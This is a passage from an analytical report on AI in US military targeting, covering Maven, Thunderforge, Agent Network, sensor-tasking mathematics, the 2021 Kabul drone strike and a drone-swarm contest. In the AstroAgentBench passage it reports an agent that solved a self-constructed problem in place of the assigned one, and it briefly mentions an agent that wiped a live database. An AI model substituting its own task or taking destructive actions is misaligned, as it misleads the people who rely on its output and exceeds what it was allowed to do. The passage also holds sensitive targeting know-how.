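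The military argued that a vendor that restricts lawful uses inserts itself into the chain of command. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that his exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The outcome changed Maven's supplier more than it changed the rules for its targeting work. Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions would have stopped a model from ranking targets for a person to approve, or required that person to see any particular evidence.

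In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different rule. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from performing authorised tasks. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

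The Pentagon turned to other vendors before a final ruling. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American, and on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. An order of 6 March had given officials 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. About a week after that deadline, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo.

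Sankar said the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that the change had no operational impact. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since he also credits easy switching between models for Palantir's growth. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he did not compare the models' accuracy.

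According to Sankar, people who build applications choose which model to use. Two officers could submit the same target list to different models and get back different rankings. New versions also arrive quickly. Kane and Chaudhry report that Pentagon strategy requires adopting frontier models within 30 days of release, and argue that the department has not expanded its capacity to test them. To find out later why Maven ranked a building third, a staff would need a counterpart to the artillery's numbered databases that records the model and its version, the wording of the request and the data searched.

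## Agent Network, Thunderforge and other US agent programmes, 2024–2026

Maven's assistants mostly respond to what users type. The Pentagon has also commissioned agents that work through long planning jobs or monitor incoming intelligence around the clock. The two main programmes are Thunderforge, for drafting war plans, and Agent Network, for turning intelligence into options for commanders. Officials have announced much more than they have demonstrated, and the clearest account of such software being used in a war comes from logistics.

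| Programme | Bought | Announced | Shown | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Prototype contract, March 2025 | Draft plans and orders, automated wargames | Pacific command planned to try it in an exercise | No public account of use in an operation |
| Agent Network | Palantir and Lumbra are suppliers, at an unpublished price | Options for commanders "within seconds" | No public demonstration | No public account |
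| Agents that staff make on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal | Google's Agent Designer tool | March 2026 | Not applicable | More than 100,000 agents in five weeks |
| Transportation Command's bots | Made by its own staff inside Maven | After the fact, in interviews | Not applicable | Summaries of cables and cargo movements during the Iran war |

### Thunderforge

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked for proposals in 2024 and gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, a company known for supplying training data to AI developers. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) lists the system's parts as Scale's agents, Microsoft's language models, and Lattice, a software platform from the weapons company Anduril. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were due to receive it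 first. The Pentagon did not publish the price, but OODA Loop's *Scale AI announces multimillion-dollar defense deal* cites an anonymous source for the "multimillion-dollar" figure.

The unit wanted software that could summarise large volumes of material, find patterns in it, and draft operations plans and orders. It also wanted to automate planning wargames, in which staff play out a proposed course of action against an imagined enemy response to see where it fails. According to the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, agents would "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". This suggests a loop in which an agent drafts a plan, a simulation plays it out, and the agent revises the plan before a staff officer reads it.

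Suppose the agents compare two ways of destroying an enemy's 100 missile launchers. Plan A strikes the launchers' depots on the first night, and plan B waits to hit the launchers on the roads. The simulation assumes that the enemy needs six hours to empty the depots, and it finds that A destroys 60 launchers and B destroys 45. If the enemy needs only two hours, A destroys 25 and B is the better plan. A planner who reads only the totals won't know that they depend on the six-hour assumption. Once the commander picks A, target developers spend the following weeks compiling folders on depots, and the officer who later approves a strike on one of them has no reason to revisit that assumption.

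Human staffs also leave assumptions unstated in their plans. Thunderforge might make this kind of error easier to catch, because software could rerun the comparison overnight with fifty different dispersal times, which few staffs could do by hand. That depends on whether planners ask for the reruns or accept the first draft sooner.

The first deployments were to cover campaign development, the allocation of resources across a region and strategic assessment, all of which come well before any single strike. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) predicted that the language models would extract details from reports and write drafts for staff officers to review, and Scale promised that its tools would be "always under human oversight". Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the software could also draw on battlefield sensors and the positions of friendly and enemy ships and aircraft. A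 planning tool with such live data could start to be used for running the battle.

There is little evidence of testing. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, described the plan but gave no results.

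### The January 2026 strategy

Agent Network began as one line in the strategy memo in which Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms from AI vendors. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, listed it among seven "pace-setting projects". It was to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", a range that covers everything from Thunderforge's work to the order to fire. The memo does not specify whether the agents would help people, as "decision support" suggests, or carry out steps themselves, as "execution" could mean.

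Hegseth gave each project a single accountable leader and six months to reach a first demonstration by the commands that would use it. He ordered that projects be measured on speed of deployment, operational cycle time, usage and effect on the mission, with future funding to depend mainly on the last two. He also told officials to treat delays from testing and certification as obstacles to eliminate, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend.) Accepting those risks may be sensible for a tool that summarises supply reports, but for one that ranks targets, it depends on how often the tool is wrong, and none of his measures counts wrong identifications.

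The memo also requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for vendors' latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary purchasing criterion. Staff using last year's model may put up with mistakes that its successor no longer makes. But test results apply only to the version tested, so a command that replaces its model every few months has to keep repeating its tests.

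Kane and Chaudhry argue that hurried evaluation defeats the rule's purpose, because operators will bypass a model if nobody has identified its weaknesses. They cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those figures are for models from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models or about an agent that can look up the answer. The complaint about testing capacity is stronger. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 repeated the one-month requirement and called for reliable, controllable AI, but according to Kane and Chaudhry it made no office responsible for reliability and control and directed no money to that work.

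### What the Agent Network announcement leaves open

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). Palantir supplies the underlying command software. Lumbra, a newer company led by military and intelligence veterans, supplies the "orchestration" software, which divides a job among several agents and passes results between them. The named partners are the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. They do not include Central Command, which ran the war with Iran and whose staff have the most recent experience of large-scale targeting.

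According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents are to "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems". Users of Maven's chat assistant choose when to ask a question and what to ask about. With continuous scanning, someone instead writes a standing instruction about what matters, and the software applies it to all incoming data.

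Suppose, to illustrate how much that instruction matters, that 100,000 reports and detections arrive in a day and 20 of them are important. A filter that catches 90 percent of the important ones and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest produces 18 useful alerts and about 500 false ones. No commander would tolerate that for long, so engineers tighten the filter until it wrongly flags only 0.05 percent, but it then catches just 60 percent of the important reports. The commander now gets 12 useful alerts among about 62 and never hears of the other eight developments. Whoever set the filter decided, perhaps months earlier, that the commander would miss more important reports in exchange for fewer false alerts.

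Findings then become options for commanders "within seconds". This seems to be the time from an agent's finding to the options appearing, and it doesn't include the time the commander has to choose between them. Getting options earlier could give a commander more time to think. But nobody can examine an image or question a weapon choice in a few seconds, so the specialists who used to handle a target before it reached the commander must either check it after the commander has seen the options or write rules in advance, as artillery staffs did with AFATDS.

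According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If accurate, this rules out what many people fear most, an agent that approves a strike or fires a weapon by itself, but it still allows agents to be used at every step of the kill chain.

| Step | What an agent could do without autonomously selecting or striking a target |
|---|---|
| Find | Filter the day's detections before a commander hears of any |
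| Fix | Label a vehicle as a launcher, or move a drone from one site to another |
| Track | Match a vehicle seen at noon with one seen at dawn |
| Target | Rank candidates, propose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and write the approval file |
| Engage | Fill in and route the order after a commander approves |
| Assess | Report that the target survived and recommend a second strike |

Officials have not said which of these jobs the agents do, or whether any of their tools have write access. These omissions do not show that agents are doing all of this, since a short public announcement is unlikely to include such details and some are probably classified. But the wording does not rule it out. If an agent ranked the candidates and a commander approved the top of the list, the Pentagon could still truthfully say that the agent had selected nothing autonomously.

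The same sentence ends with a promise that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Commanders were never literally in charge of every decision in the older process either, so the phrase probably refers to final approvals. The department also promises rigorous testing throughout development, but does not say what the tests measure or what result would stop deployment.

### What has happened since

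Hegseth's six-month deadline for first demonstrations passed on 9 July. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had missed it and had made no statements about the projects' status. But the June announcement was a statement about one of the projects, and the Pentagon may not have missed the deadline for all seven. Swarm Forge, the drone project, had held an event in Florida in January and scheduled another for June, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. The memo also did not require the demonstrations to be public. However, the Pentagon has not publicised any demonstration or test result for Agent Network.

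Most news since September has concerned the office in charge. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, following an order from President Trump to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The new name marks no technical advance. Stanley, who leads the office, said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and that existing programmes would continue (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Later that month the office's website listed only Stanley and his deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). The strategy had promised a single accountable leader for each pace-setting project, but outsiders can no longer look up who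 those leaders are.

Real use is easier to find outside targeting. When the Iran war began, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data scientists on the floor of its operations centre and asked for a working prototype within 24 hours of each request. They made about 33 applications in two weeks, all inside Maven. One bot read incoming State Department cables and summarised those that affected the command, such as those on overflight permission. Vincent (2026), *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that another bot summarised the last day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that had occupied four or five people for hours.

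This is good evidence that such software can save a staff a lot of time, although the command gave no error rate. Staff could also check many of the answers. If the summary lists six late aircraft, for example, somebody can count them. No comparable record exists for checking a report that a building is a command post, which may remain uncertain even after a strike.

The Army is also preparing agents to work on computer networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a plan for a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. Biddle (2026) obtained documents on agents for hacking adversaries and reported on them in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*.

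### Keeping track of the agents

Anyone with access to the Pentagon's chatbot portal can now make an agent. Military and civilian staff made more than 100,000 agents in the five weeks after Google's Agent Designer became available there. Potomac Officers Club, citing Breaking Defense, attributes this figure to an unnamed Pentagon source. The agents' tasks ranged from drafting reports to analysing images.

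Reviewing 100,000 agents at one hour each would take about 50 people a year, and by then staff would have changed many of the agents and the models underneath them. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme conceded that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. Governing all of them will be "nearly impossible", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, though the phrase is the outlet's paraphrase.

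The Pentagon does not need to govern all its agents equally. An agent that tidies meeting notes can go without much review. Officials could focus on agents that have write access to military systems or whose output feeds a target folder. Agents that feed target folders are harder to identify, because an analyst can paste in a summary from a report-drafting agent, and the folder may not record where it came from. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One of a company whose agent wiped a live database. He wants every agent to have limits, a log and a person accountable for it.

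A shortage of secure computers may slow these programmes. Harper reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges and said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. Agents that scan continuously would add to the load. New models can also be slow to arrive. ChatGPT and Grok joined the chatbot portal only on 31 August 2026, an addition that Vincent (2026) called long-anticipated in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

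### The argument from computational complexity

Vishal Sikka, a former SAP executive, argued in July 2025 that some tasks people give to agents are beyond what language models can compute. Defense One cited his argument as a counterpoint to the Agent Network announcement. If he is right, more testing would not make the models reliable at those tasks.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of a given length, it does about the same amount of arithmetic, c, for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. A model that writes k tokens therefore performs at most k × c operations. If every method of solving a task needs more operations than that, the model cannot have worked out the answer, and a correct answer would be luck or memory. The time-hierarchy theorem in computer science proves that such tasks exist for any limit of this kind,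 and that a computer with enough extra time can solve some of them.

If each of 20 weapons can be assigned to any of 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ possible assignments, or about 10²⁶. A model that performed a trillion operations per token would have to write a hundred trillion tokens to perform even one operation for each assignment. Some methods avoid checking every assignment, but no known method is fast for every large case.

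The mathematics is sound, but the limit applies to every computer and to people, and it constrains an agent much less than a model that answers alone. An agent can write at length before it answers, which raises k, or it can write a short tool call that passes the assignment to an optimisation program. Such a program can usually solve a case of this size, and its computation does not count towards k × c, though the agent still has to enter the right values and probabilities.

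Results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also suggest that the limit rarely matters in practice, at least for software work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR measured "time horizons", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Sikka's warning about non-trivial complexity is hard to reconcile with models that finish more than a day's skilled work, even if only half the time.

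However, a 50 percent success rate is a poor standard for a target file. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Real failures are unlikely to follow such a simple rule, but the calculation shows that a model with a long horizon can still fall far short of high reliability.

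METR's tasks also have checkable answers, and most involve software, where a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. In targeting, the enemy may have put out decoys, the newest image may be six hours old, and the truth may come out only after the strike. In the quarry example, the approval file omitted the farm because the software had dropped an older report, and more computing power would not have corrected the omission.

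## Automated sensor tasking and the evidence the approver sees

The quarry file also had no new picture of the farm, because the agent's draft tasking had sent the drone to the quarry. US intelligence agencies were automating parts of sensor tasking before language-model agents existed.

### From a question to a picture

A collection manager makes sure that sensors serve specific intelligence needs tied to an operation's objectives, as the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, describes the job. If a commander wants to find an enemy headquarters, the work goes roughly like this:

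1. Question: the commander asks where the enemy brigade has its headquarters.
2. Requirement: analysts list things a sensor could observe at a suspect building, such as antennas, guards or bursts of radio traffic. They also set a time after which the answer is useless.
3. Priority: the collection manager checks that nobody has already answered the request, then ranks it against all the others.
4. Sensor choice: the manager compares the available sensors by range, level of detail, arrival time and ability to cope with the weather.
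5. Tasking: a unit receives the order and flies the drone.
6. Product: analysts turn the video into a report, such as "two vehicles with antennas at 14:10", and the requester judges whether it answers the question.

The answer often raises another question, and the process starts again. Collection managers are also expected to use several kinds of sensor, since an enemy can learn to fool one. They are expected to tell requesters what hasn't been collected, too. An analyst who knows that cloud hid the building all day won't take the absence of reported vehicles as evidence that none were there.

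### Tipping, cueing and Sentient

In tipping and cueing, a detection by one sensor prompts software to point another sensor at the same place. For example, if a satellite picked up a radio transmitter near the suspect building, a second satellite would photograph the building on its next pass without an analyst requesting it.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, developed this idea in a research programme called Sentient. According to the NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019), a declassified summary, the agency needed automated tasking because demand for intelligence was growing while its staff shrank. People first break an intelligence problem down into the signs to look for and the sensors that might detect them, and store the result as a "mission thread". Sentient then combines incoming data, sends alerts and drives further collection. People therefore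 still do most of the first two steps, and software can do much of the next three. Like the artillery staffs who wrote guidance for AFATDS, the people who write mission threads make their choices before any particular detection occurs.

Sentient was also meant to find things nobody had requested. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019) lists cataloguing normal patterns and detecting anomalous behaviour among the program's aims. In 2021, Sentient detected a "tic tac" shaped object less than 10 metres long that did not look like a typical aircraft, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified records. Anomaly detection can alert an analyst to something unexpected, but it measures how unusual something is, and most unusual things are not hostile.

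The designers planned a display to help analysts "understand the automated decisions". The declassified documents mention no similar display for an officer approving a strike, who may work in a different organisation and see only a finished report.

### Choosing the next look by information gain

Software that controls sensors needs a way to compare possible looks (single observations by one sensor). A standard measure is expected information gain, or how much a look should reduce uncertainty on average. *Sensor Selection Based on Generalized Information Gain for Target Tracking* (2013) lists measures of this kind among the usual criteria for choosing sensors. The NRO's declassified documents do not show whether Sentient uses expected information gain.

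If p is the current probability that a building is military, the uncertainty about it, or entropy, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is measured in bits. It is 1 when p is 50 percent and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of a look is

H(p) − Σᵣ P(r) × H(pᵣ)

where r is a possible result, P(r) is the chance of getting it, and pᵣ is the probability that the building is military after that result. In words, the gain is today's uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the look.

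Take a building with a 20 percent chance of being military, and two sensors with invented but plausible error rates.

| | Camera looks for vehicles | Receiver listens for military radio |
|---|---|---|
| Sign appears if the site is military | 80% | 50% |
| Sign appears if the site is civilian | 40% | 5% |
| Overall chance of the sign appearing | 48% | 14% |
| Probability of military use if it appears | 33% | 71% |
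| Probability of military use if it does not | 8% | 12% |
| Expected information gain | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |

The receiver is about twice as informative as the camera, although it will probably detect nothing, so software that maximises information gain would choose it. An agent told to "find evidence that this is a headquarters" might reasonably choose the camera because it is more than three times as likely to produce a confirming sign, even though that choice would yield less information.

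Engineers can also work out the order of sensor looks in advance. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013), a paper on finding faulty sensors, describes using entropy to build a decision tree beforehand, because following the tree is faster than repeating the calculation each time. If a targeting system worked this way, someone would have decided before the operation which look follows each result.

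Information gain also depends on the question the software is set to answer. A look into the building's courtyard may reveal nothing about whether the building is a headquarters, so its gain for that question is zero. The same look might show that a family lives there, but the software gives it no priority unless it is also configured to reduce uncertainty about civilians.

### What agents can do with sensors

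*Sentient (intelligence analysis system)*, an encyclopedia article, reports that NRO director Christopher Scolese said in 2025 that the agency's goal was to stop tasking satellites one at a time and move to constellations that interpret plain-language requests and coordinate their own sensors.

The philosopher Davidovic (2026) discusses Lattice, the Anduril platform that is also part of Thunderforge, in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*. Lattice can recommend sending a drone to collect more information when data are poor or confidence is low, and it can pass orders to the drones connected to it. Davidovic found no public evidence that a language model runs Lattice, and she says it is unclear how far militaries have got in using agents for this role. She expects such agents to task a second sensor without going back to the operator, and to decide when they have enough information.

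Civilian research has gone further in public. The review *Agentic AI in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes UAV-CodeAgents, a system in which one agent splits a surveillance instruction into subtasks for other agents that fly drones, observe and report. The survey *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) argues for putting language models aboard satellites because people could not continuously supervise every decision across thousands of them. The satellites would negotiate which of them observes what and exchange summaries instead of raw observations. Sending summaries saves scarce bandwidth, but if a satellite discards the raw images, nobody on the ground can check its summary against them.

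*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents plan such work. Five agent systems had two hours for each of 35 space-planning problems, and a separate program checked their plans. Two systems produced a valid plan every time. The best agent scored 73 against 76 for specialised software in scheduling observations by manoeuvrable satellites, and 69 against 62 in allocating antenna time to spacecraft. It scored much lower than the software, 69 against 96, in stereo imaging, which needs matching pictures from different angles. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do.

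One failure matters more for targeting than the scores do. On some stereo problems, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 constructed a plausible problem from the case files and optimised for that instead of the one it was given. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the stereo failures to an ambiguity in their instructions. If a military agent did the same, the pictures in a target file would be genuine, but an approver would have little chance of noticing that they were collected to answer a different question.

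### Two files on the same building

Sensor tasking limits what evidence the approver can see, because a file cannot contain a result that nobody collected. But the choice of where to look does not by itself mislead an approver who sees every result. If the approver also knows how often each sign appears at military and civilian sites, the correct probability that a site is military is the same whether a person, an agent or a coin toss picked the sensor. The greater danger is that the approver sees only some of the results.

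In this example, the agent uses only the camera to examine the earlier building, which has a 20 percent chance of being military. The sign appears in 80 percent of looks at military sites and 40 percent of looks at civilian ones. The agent looks four times and sees the sign twice.

Out of 1,000 such buildings, 200 are military and 800 are civilian. Two looks would both indicate military use for 128 of the military buildings (200 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 128 of the civilian ones (800 × 0.4 × 0.4). An approver shown only those two looks should therefore put the chance of military use at 50 percent.

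The sign is absent in 20 percent of looks at military sites and 60 percent of looks at civilian ones. After two further looks without the sign, about 5 military buildings (128 × 0.2 × 0.2) and 46 civilian ones (128 × 0.6 × 0.6) would remain. An approver shown all four looks, in any order, should put the chance that the building is military at 10 percent.

Both approvers have reasoned correctly from accurate pictures, yet one thinks the building is five times as likely to be military as the other does. This could happen without the agent deliberately hiding anything, for example if it used a template with a box for "supporting evidence" and no box for anything else.

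A file that includes only confirming pictures becomes less reliable as the number of looks increases. With four looks, 52 percent of civilian buildings will show the sign at least twice, and with ten looks, 95 percent will. An agent that can easily order another pass could therefore assemble two confirming pictures of almost any building in town.

The calculation also assumes that each look is independent. If both confirming pictures were taken ten minutes apart and show the same parked truck, the second adds almost nothing and the estimate should stay near 33 percent. An approver skimming the file may well count them as two pieces of evidence.

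### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

People made a similar mistake when no agent was choosing where the sensors looked. Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and many Afghans at Kabul airport, as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that US intelligence had linked to the Islamic State. Reports had warned of an attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, and one arrived at 8:52 in the morning. The team running the operation followed it for eight hours and then hit it with a missile, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

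The table draws on General Kenneth McKenzie's briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021), Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, and a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald.

| What the drones showed | How the strike cell read it | The later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at the compound | The car in the warnings | The most common vehicle in Afghanistan |
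| A man handing over a bag | A possible bomb, since the airport bomber had used a computer bag | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
| Men unloading jugs at a second compound | A supply drop, which an intelligence report had just mentioned | A stop at the aid organisation's office |
| Men loading containers into the boot | Explosives | Probably water |

None of these signs could do much to distinguish a bomber from an aid worker. If ordinary drivers produce a sign almost as often as attackers do, seeing it should barely change the estimate that a driver is an attacker. Eight hours of such signs can still be weak evidence. McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but he also said there had been no time to study the normal pattern of life around the target. Both statements are plausible, because the cell spent its time watching one car and had little to compare it with. McKenzie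 said his staff tracked other people less closely because they lacked the resources.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The general told reporters that his team had weeks to study the same data that the strike cell had to assess in hours (Vergun, *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul*).

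Checking who occupied the second compound would probably have been most useful. The car stopped there in the morning and again for nearly two hours in the afternoon, but commanders did not know that it was an aid office. Knowing this would have offered an ordinary explanation for the bags and containers, though it would not have proved Ahmadi innocent. A search of the right records might have been enough to find this out, without a drone.

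According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), the cell also missed at least one child who was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, although Said described this as not "100 percent obvious" even to later reviewers. Giving an approver all the footage therefore does not guarantee that anyone will notice what matters in it.

### Could software have looked better?

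There is a good case that automated sensor tasking could improve the evidence the approver sees. The National Reconnaissance Office (2019) promoted Sentient as a way to let analysts concentrate on understanding a situation. Davidovic, who opposes many military uses of agents, accepts that they would probably choose sensors better and faster than people do. A program that maximises information gain is also not biased towards confirming results. It would have sent the receiver to the suspect building even though the receiver would probably have picked up nothing.

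Wider coverage could help even more by showing how common a suspicious sign is. If software in Kabul had followed twenty white Corollas instead of one, and twelve of the drivers had picked up bags and carried containers, the cell would have had reason to doubt its reading of Ahmadi's day. The 40 percent in the building example can come only from watching civilian sites, which a busy staff has little time to do.

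But if the software's figure is wrong, the error will affect every file, whereas a dozen analysts would at least make different mistakes. If the sign really appears in 70 percent of looks at civilian buildings, two confirming looks justify an estimate of only 25 percent, but a program that assumes the rate is 40 percent will report 50 percent each time. Neither the NRO's documents nor Anduril's description of Lattice, as Davidovic quotes it, includes a count of false identifications with and without automated tasking, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

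Davidovic concludes that human judgement becomes ineffectual in the parts of the kill chain where these agents work. She considers a ban on using them to combine sensor data and manage battles, but rejects it as unrealistic. Her conclusion seems right for an approver who receives a finished file and must say yes or no, but an approver who can see how the agent searched, and can extend the search, has more evidence to judge by.

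### Giving the approver a way to check

A log of sensor looks is the easiest remedy. In the building example, one line reading "four looks, two without the sign" would lower the first approver's estimate from 50 percent to 10.

Skipped observations are harder to record because there are so many. In one scheduling problem that Wang and colleagues describe, a valid plan left 532 of 1,947 observation tasks undone. No approver could read a list that long for every file, but the software could show the most informative observation it had skipped. For the building at 10 percent, that might be a check with the radio receiver. Detecting a signal would raise the estimate to 53 percent, and detecting none would lower it to 6 percent.

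Another remedy is to task a sensor to disprove the identification. Said recommended a similar check by a person, a "red team" member in the strike cell who would challenge its conclusions. Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) quotes him explaining that the activity on the screen "could be nefarious" but "could also be very benign". Before submitting a file, an agent could be required to look for a sign that is common at civilian sites and rare at military ones. Suppose children come and go in 60 percent of morning looks at civilian buildings and 5 percent of those at military ones. If the estimated probability that a building is military is 50 percent, seeing children lowers it to 8 percent, while not seeing them raises it to 70. When the target is military, the check will usually raise the estimate, so the commander loses little except time.

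The test must be one that the identification could fail. An agent that looks for children at three in the morning meets the requirement without learning anything, because children are unlikely to be outside then. Someone outside the search should therefore decide what counts as a test, or it should be set out in a list written beforehand. There is also little evidence that a red team would have saved Ahmadi's family. An official familiar with Said's report told the Associated Press that better communication might have raised more doubts about the strike without preventing it.

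The approver could also order another drone pass. At Kabul, the car parked at 4:51 and the missile struck at 4:53, because the cell feared the car could reach the airport within moments. A building gives an approver more time, but each extra pass takes a drone away from another request. At forty files an hour, most files could not get one. An approver limited to five passes a night could reserve them for files whose logs show conflicting results, and could ask "Who uses this building?" instead of "Can you confirm the headquarters?"

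## Plain-language control of drones and the Pentagon's swarm contest

An officer who wants another drone pass usually has to ask a trained drone operator. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that would remove the need for that operator by letting any service member direct a group of aerial drones, boats and ground vehicles with an ordinary spoken or typed sentence. The Pentagon calls this software an "orchestrator". A sentence rarely contains every detail a drone needs to carry out an order, so the orchestrator has to supply the rest.

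### The contest

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which also bought Thunderforge, launched the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office in Special Operations Command. The group grew out of Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), a commander's main problem is that few units can follow the Ukrainian practice of assigning a soldier to fly each drone, and buying more drones does not solve it. Earlier Navy swarm trials were much simpler. One used about a dozen boats in very basic manoeuvres, and another followed a choreographed routine.

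Companies had 12 days to apply. They had to be ready to start testing within 10 days of selection, with harder tests to follow over six months, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). DIU (2026) planned to drop any company that failed a round and to move successful ones straight into follow-on contracts.

Most of what outsiders know about the entrants comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. The table draws on Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), and *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg report that NDTV reprinted.

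| Bidder | Outcome | Planned role of the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI | Selected | Work on the whole project |
| Applied Intuition, with OpenAI | Selected | OpenAI's technology turns spoken orders into digital instructions |
| A second defence company, with OpenAI | Selected | The same |
| Google | Selected, but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review | Not public |
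| Anthropic | Not selected | Claude translates the commander's intent and coordinates the fleet |

The contest has five phases, according to Manson. The first covers software alone, and later ones use real vehicles. A Pentagon description of the task lists "target-related awareness and sharing" among the later stages and finishes with "launch to termination". "Termination" could mean the end of any flight, which for an expendable attack drone is at its target. Michael Dodd, a senior DIU official, said the software would directly affect the vehicles' "lethality", so the Pentagon intends to use it for more than surveillance.

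The first Swarm Forge experiment, a separate test on 8 January, shows what such an ending might look like. One drone led three others into three mock tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader would "identify what needs to be hit", but Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both statements could be true if the operator marked the tanks and the leader drone had to find them again from the air. In that case, the software could still have led the drones to the wrong vehicle after a person had chosen the right one.

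The Pentagon announced on 19 November that it had "advanced" the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The report includes no winner or test results, which the Pentagon promised to publish when the contest is complete. The contest, meant to take six months, was therefore still open ten months after its launch.

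### From a sentence to a flight

An officer in charge of several drones might say, "Keep an eye on the bridge until the convoy is clear." An orchestrator could handle the order in six stages.

| Stage | What happens to the order | What should do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | The officer's voice becomes a written sentence | A speech-recognition model |
| Text to structured task | The sentence becomes a form with fields for the action, the object, the end condition and what to do if the drone loses sight of the object | A language model |
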